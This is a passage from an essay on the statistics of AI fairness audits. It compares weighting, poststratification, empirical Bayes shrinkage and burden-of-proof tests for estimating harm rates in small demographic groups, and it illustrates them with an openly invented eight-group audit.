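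He also describes two surveys of New Yorkers in which the share of adults in good health rose by 3.4 points according to weighted averages and by 6.6 points according to a regression that controlled for the weighting variables. He trusted the weighted estimate more because his team had designed those weights to estimate citywide averages.

Lohr (2007), in *Comment*, defends weights that don't depend on the outcome. Gelman's approach implies different weights for each question, so an audit would in effect use one mix of prompts for stereotyping and another for refusals, and related results might be inconsistent with each other. Lohr also wants a procedure that a statistician can defend to "anyone who is hoping to see your survey yield a particular result." A developer that audits its own model fits that description, and fixed weights leave it less room to adjust the answer.

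In another reply, titled *Comment*, Breidt and Opsomer (2007) value the way weights divide the labour between data collectors and analysts. The people who collect the data know how they sampled and can put that knowledge into one column of weights, which analysts can then use without the confidential details. An AI company could likewise publish verdicts and weights without revealing its prompts or how it sorted them, whereas poststratification requires each prompt's type label.

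Gelman's worry that models with too many interactions are unstable also applies to weighting. A further *Comment* (2007) observes that weighting every cell separately is equivalent to a regression with all possible interactions and no smoothing. The 3.0% estimate for G is weighted this way.

*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) makes the two approaches easier to compare by calculating the weights that a fitted model implicitly gives each observation. The method also covers logistic models, where Gelman's algebra doesn't apply. One test used a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surnames. Adjusted to the US population, the figure was 29% with a multilevel model and 26% with *raking*, which adjusts weights until the sample matches the population on each variable. The model's standard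 error was smaller, at about 1.6 percentage points compared with 2.1. But its implicit weights left the sample badly unbalanced on the combination of education and decade of marriage, which the model didn't include and which raking happened to balance.

Giordano and colleagues recommend this check for every such model. In an audit, it applies to the combination of group and prompt type. In a model with separate effects for each but no interaction, adversarial prompts raise the log-odds of harm by the same amount for G and A, but the invented data suggest that the increase may differ between the groups.

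Evaluators have an easier task than pollsters because they usually choose the sampling probabilities, have no survey nonresponse, and may need only a few prompt types. For a small group, it therefore makes sense to model the prompt types, poststratify, and report the counts for each type. Weighted pseudo-likelihood is more useful to outside analysts who have the weights but not the prompt types.

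## Does shrinkage hide harm to small groups?

Empirical Bayes cut G's estimated harm rate from 30% to 12.8%, mostly because of results for other groups. One objection is that shrinkage protects the model and not the people. The groups with the fewest prompts are shrunk the most, and they often have few prompts because they are small minorities or because nobody thought to test them. If G's true rate is 30%, repeated audits of this size would give an average estimate of 12.8%, which is less than two points above the centre, so a developer would see nothing to fix.

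*MESD* (2026) proposes a measure of how consistently classifiers explain their decisions across groups. In a dataset on reoffending, a small group had a stability score of 0.65, while the other three groups scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Shrinkage moved the small group's score towards the overall mean, which the paper presents as evidence that shrinkage works. But the gap would have narrowed in the same way whether it was noise or a real difference.

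Supporters of shrinkage reply that G's raw rate would usually be even further from the truth. If G's true rate were 11%, ten prompts would still produce three or more harmful outputs about 9% of the time. Which estimate is better depends on how unusual G is.

### The break-even point

Let $d$ be the distance between a group's true rate and the centre, $s$ its standard error, and $w$ the weight on its own raw mean. The raw mean has an expected squared error of $s^2$. The shrunken estimate has less variance but some bias, and its expected squared error is $w^2s^2 + (1-w)^2d^2$. Shrinkage therefore helps the group if

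$$(1-w)^2d^2 < (1-w^2)s^2$$

Since $1-w^2 = (1-w)(1+w)$, dividing both sides by $(1-w)^2$ and taking the square root gives

$$|d| < s\sqrt{\frac{1+w}{1-w}} = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\tau^2}$$

*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of empirical Bayes in economics, proves the same result in different units. A group gains from shrinkage if it lies within $\sqrt{2+s^2/\tau^2}$ between-group standard deviations of the centre.

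With a $\tau$ of 3.2 points, G has a standard error of 9.7 points and a weight of about 0.095, so its break-even distance is 10.7 points. The centre is 11.0%, so shrinkage makes G's estimate worse if its true rate exceeds about 22%. Group A's break-even distance is only 5.0 points, which corresponds to a true rate of 16%. Shrinkage helps G over a wider range because G's raw mean is less precise than A's.

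This calculation keeps the sampling variance fixed at its value for the pooled rate. In fact, a raw mean gets noisier as the true rate rises towards 50%, and allowing for this moves G's break-even point to about 26%. Here are the typical errors for ten prompts, using the actual variance at each rate:

| G's true rate | Typical error of raw mean | Average shrunken estimate | Typical error of shrunken estimate |
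|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 points | 10.4% | 5.5 points |
| 11% | 9.9 points | 11.0% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 12.6 points | 11.9% | 8.2 points |
| 30% | 14.5 points | 12.8% | 17.2 points |
| 40% | 15.5 points | 13.8% | 26.3 points |

When the true rate is 20%, the shrunken estimate is closer to the truth than the raw mean in about 70% of audits, but when the true rate is 30%, the raw mean is closer in about 70%.

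G's true rate can't be 30% if $\tau$, the spread of the eight true rates, is actually 3.2 points. Even if G accounted for nearly all of that spread, its rate would be only about eight points from the average. If G's rate were 30% and the other seven were 9%, $\tau$ would be 7.4 points. The main danger for G is therefore that the evaluator has underestimated $\tau$, which can easily happen with only eight groups.

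An extreme result partly corrects this error. If all ten of G's outputs had been harmful, the estimate of $\tau$ would have risen to 15 points and G's estimated rate to 74%. Shrinkage is therefore more likely to hide a rate two or three times the average than one close to 100%.

### A lower average error can leave one group worse off

Suppose G's true rate is 30%, every other group's is 11%, and the evaluator shrinks with a $\tau$ of 3.2 points. The estimates for the other seven groups improve, and the total expected squared error across all eight falls by about 30% compared with the raw means. But the expected squared error for G, the one group with a serious problem, rises by 42%.

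*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes a similar problem in prediction, where a small overall loss can hide a larger change in how errors are distributed between groups.

Hull and Kolesár point out that the raw estimate has the lowest worst-case error for any single unit, because its expected squared error is the same however unusual the unit is. Shrinkage loses that protection but lowers the average error across units. They recommend it for decisions about many units at once, but advise against it for a researcher studying one particular teacher. Their advice against it also applies to an evaluator investigating a complaint about G.

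### When a group isn't like the others

Ordinary shrinkage treats the groups as exchangeable. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which concerns subgroups in clinical trials, considers this reasonable in many settings when the groups are levels of a single variable. Treating levels of different variables, such as sex and region, as exchangeable is a much stronger assumption. An audit makes this stronger assumption if it shrinks the rates for women, Muslims and people over 80 towards one centre.

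An evaluator who already has evidence about a group can use it to set that group's centre. For example, if a large test of an earlier version of the model found a harm rate of 20% for G, using 20% as G's centre would raise its estimate from 12.8% to 21%. But the centre gets about 90% of the weight in that estimate, so the evaluator needs good evidence for it from outside the audit. G's 30% raw mean can't justify a higher centre, because that would count the same ten prompts twice.

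Hull and Kolesár's school data show that group size can be similarly informative. They estimated how much 116 schools in North Carolina improved pupils' test scores. Among middle schools, those with noisier estimates tended to improve scores less. When the standard error was twice as large, the school's effect was about 0.18 lower on average, a difference larger than the standard deviation between schools. Elementary schools showed no clear relationship.

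Hull and Kolesár prove that shrinkage still lowers the average error if unusual units don't tend to have larger standard errors. The middle schools appear to violate this condition, and small groups in an audit might too. One remedy is to let the centre depend on the standard error, as Chen does for neighbourhoods. Other predictors may add little, since in the school data eight predictors reduced the estimated mean squared error by only 4.5% compared with shrinkage that used none.

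Another response is to change the assumed distribution of true rates. Under a normal distribution, very unusual groups are extremely rare. The *horseshoe* prior, which the clinical-trials paper examines, pulls most effects strongly towards zero but leaves a few large ones almost unchanged. Under this prior, exchangeability means that the analyst doesn't know which groups are different, not that all the groups' effects are similar in size.

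A simpler example is a model in which 90% of groups have a rate of 10% and the rest, the badly treated groups, have a rate of 30%. After three harmful outputs in ten, G has a 34% chance of being badly treated, and its estimate is 16.8%. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread gives almost the same estimate, 16.6%. With nine harmful outputs in 30, however, the two-type model raises G's estimate to 28%, while the normal one gives only 21%. Heavy tails make it possible to distinguish a badly treated group with fewer prompts, but ten are still too few.

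### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage protects unusual cases such as the baseball player Roberto Clemente. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend this idea to several measurements per unit. For a single rate, their method starts with the group's distance from the centre in standard units:

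$$z_k = \frac{\hat p_k - m}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s_k^2}}$$

Ordinary shrinkage moves the raw mean by $(1-w_k)\sqrt{\tau^2+s_k^2}\;z_k$ towards the centre. The limited version uses the same formula but replaces $z_k$ with $c$ if $z_k > c$, and with $-c$ if $z_k < -c$.

With $c = 1$, shrinkage can move G's estimate by at most 9.2 points, so the estimate is 20.8% instead of 12.8%. E's rises from 12.8% to 14.5%, H's falls from 9.9% to 9.2%, and the other five stay the same. If we again hold the sampling variance fixed, G's typical error can't exceed about 13 points, however unusual its true rate is. Under ordinary shrinkage, the error keeps growing as G's true rate gets further from the centre.

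The limit costs some accuracy for typical groups. If the true rates are normal and the evaluator knows $m$ and $\tau$, the share of the average improvement that it gives up is

$$2\left[(1+c^2)\bigl(1-\Phi(c)\bigr) - c\,\phi(c)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the normal distribution's cumulative probability and density. This is 15% for $c=1$ and 5% for $c=1.5$, which would put G at about 16%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest choosing $c$ by deciding how much of the average improvement to give up for protection against large individual errors. For a small audit, this seems a sensible compromise if the evaluator has to publish one number per group. The evaluator should fix $c$ in advance, since it can move G's estimate by several points.

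### Spread, ranks and thresholds

Even when each shrunken estimate is reasonable, a table of them makes the groups look more similar than they are. In the audit, the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, less than half the $\tau$ of 3.2 used to calculate them. The same happens in Hull and Kolesár's analysis of elementary schools, where the standard deviation is 0.121 for the raw estimates, 0.109 after subtracting noise, and 0.097 for the shrunken estimates. An evaluator who wants to report how much groups differ should report the standard deviation after subtracting noise, which estimates $\tau$ directly.

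*Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials* (2023) describes two kinds of estimate that correct the spread of shrunken estimates. One of them, constrained Bayes, moves the shrunken estimates away from their average until their spread matches the expected spread of the true values. Here, it roughly doubles each estimate's distance from the average, which puts G at 14.7% and H at 8.8%.

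Shen and Louis's *triple-goal* estimates aim for good ranks, a good histogram and reasonable individual values, all from one set of numbers. The method first ranks the groups by their *expected rank*, which for group $k$ is

$$\bar R_k = \sum_j P(p_k \ge p_j \mid \text{data})$$

It then estimates the distribution of true rates, takes eight evenly spaced percentiles from it, and assigns them to the groups by rank, with the highest percentile going to the highest-ranked group.

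The evaluator can also report the probability that each group's rate exceeds a threshold. The table uses a threshold of 15% and the normal model with a $\tau$ of 3.2 points.

| Group | Shrunken estimate | Triple-goal estimate | Expected rank (8 = most harm) | Probability that rate exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.3% | 11.3% | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| B | 9.4% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| C | 12.5% | 12.3% | 5.8 | 16% |
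| D | 9.9% | 8.4% | 3.7 | 3% |
| E | 12.8% | 15.6% | 6.0 | 22% |
| F | 9.9% | 9.5% | 3.7 | 4% |
| G | 12.8% | 13.6% | 5.9 | 23% |
| H | 9.9% | 10.4% | 3.7 | 4% |

The expected ranks run only from 3.2 to 6.0, so the audit gives little information about the groups' order. This uncertainty is not visible in the triple-goal estimates. D, F and H have almost identical shrunken estimates and expected ranks, but the method spreads them over two points because it must assign each a different percentile. With so few groups, the triple-goal estimates are better for showing the overall spread than for describing any one group.

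The threshold probabilities are more useful for deciding which groups to investigate. E has a slightly higher shrunken estimate than G, but G is slightly more likely to be above 15%, because its rate is less certain. Lin and colleagues show that ranking units by these probabilities is close to optimal for finding, for example, the worst tenth, if the threshold is set so that about a tenth of units exceed it. They also warn that even optimal ranks can be poor, and recommend always reporting how reliable the ranks are.

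These probabilities still depend on $\tau$. With a $\tau$ of 7.0 points, G's chance of exceeding 15% rises from 23% to 69%. An evaluator should report both figures.

### Should small groups face a different standard?

Some definitions of fairness reduce the importance of small groups openly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to stop classifiers from passing a fairness check on race and gender separately while failing on combinations of them. For example, a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women can accept half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women at all. They therefore check every combination, but multiply each group's gap by its share of the population:

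$$\text{group's share} \times |\text{group's rate} - \text{overall rate}| \le \gamma$$

Their reason is statistical. An evaluator can't estimate rates accurately for arbitrarily small groups, so the definition lets very small ones deviate.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this weighting violates *minimal justice*, the principle that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, especially those that already face discrimination. The weighting allows a group a twentieth the size of another to have a gap twenty times as large. Ferrara and colleagues also criticise it for protecting small groups too little.

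The invented audit shows the effect, if we assume that each group's share of the prompts matches its share of real use. After weighting, G's gap of 19.5 points counts as only 0.42 points, while C's gap of 4.5 points counts as 0.58. With $\gamma$ set at 0.5 points, the model would fail because of B, C and E, but not G. With $\gamma$ at 2 points, even the largest possible gap for G would not make the model fail.

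The weighting also discourages data collection if the evaluator takes the shares from the sample. If G had 12 harmful outputs in 40 prompts instead of 3 in 10, its weighted gap would rise from 0.42 to about 1.5 points. The model would fail because of G, even though G's observed rate would still be 30%.

Shrinkage doesn't lower the standard in this way, but it can require much stronger evidence from small groups. Suppose the evaluator flags any group whose estimate exceeds 15%, keeping $\tau$ at 3.2 points and the centre at 11.0%. Group A would be flagged if at least 34 of its 200 outputs were harmful (17%), while group G would need at least 6 of 10 (60%).

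| Group and estimate | Chance of a flag if true rate is 10.5% | Chance of a flag if true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A, raw mean | 2% | Over 99% |
| A, shrunken | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| G, raw mean | 28% | 85% |
| G, shrunken | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The shrunken rule would miss severe harm to G 95% of the time, but the raw rule would wrongly flag G far more often than A. Hull and Kolesár make the same point about schools. Those with noisy estimates are less likely to be selected when the estimates are shrunk and more likely when they are raw, and either could seem unfair.

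They suggest stating the concern explicitly and adjusting the cut-off for each level of precision. If the evaluator flagged G whenever its shrunken estimate exceeded 12.5%, three harmful outputs would be enough to flag it. This cut-off would catch a true rate of 30% in 62% of audits and give a false alarm in 8%. The evaluator can then choose how to balance missed harm against false alarms instead of accepting the balance that the shrinkage formula produces.

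### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that apply the same limit to every group. The tests check whether the model performs well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all of them. The paper's examples use accuracy, but the tests also work for harm rates. Let $L$ be the highest acceptable harm rate and $SE_g$ the standard error for group $g$.

The *optimist's* test presumes that the model is fair, and rejects this only if, for at least one group,

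$$\hat p_g - 1.64\,SE_g > L$$

The *pessimist's* test presumes that it is unfair, and clears it only if, for every group,

$$\hat p_g + 1.64\,SE_g < L$$

Each test has a 5% error rate for a single group, before any correction for testing several. With the textbook standard error, even the pessimist would clear H after ten harmless outputs, so Wilson limits are safer. Here are the verdicts for three groups with a limit of 15%:

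| Group | Raw mean | 90% Wilson interval | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 7.0% to 14.0% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| G | 30.0% | 12.7% to 55.8% | Acceptable | Not shown to be acceptable |
| H | 0.0% | 0.0% to 21.3% | Acceptable | Not shown to be acceptable |

Groups G and H have the highest and lowest raw means in the audit, but each test gives both the same verdict. With ten prompts each, their verdicts depend more on the burden of proof than on their results. The optimist would clear all eight groups, and the pessimist would clear only A and B.

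Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test can favor developers who collect less data. If G had 12 harmful outputs in 40 prompts, its lower limit would rise to about 20% and the model would fail, so a developer who suspects a problem has a reason not to test further. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, the optimist's score nevertheless tended to improve with more data, but those experiments also trained the classifier on the added data. Extra audit prompts don't improve a chatbot, so this result offers little reassurance here.

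The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect more data, but a group with too few prompts will fail even if every output is harmless. With a 15% limit and the exact binomial method, a group needs at least 19 prompts to pass. A developer could avoid failing by leaving small groups off the list, so someone else should choose the groups.

The right presumption depends on how the evaluator will use the result. The optimist's test suits a public accusation, because an evaluator should have strong evidence before making one. If the evaluator wants to claim that the model is safe for every group, the pessimist's test is more suitable, particularly if the possible harm is serious.

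Shrunken intervals can undermine that stricter standard. With a $\tau$ of 3.2 points, the upper end of H's interval falls from 21.3% to 14.8%, just below the limit, so the pessimist would clear H after ten prompts. Most of the evidence would come from the model's results for other groups. To show that the model is safe for H using H's own prompts, the developer needs at least nine more, all with harmless outputs.
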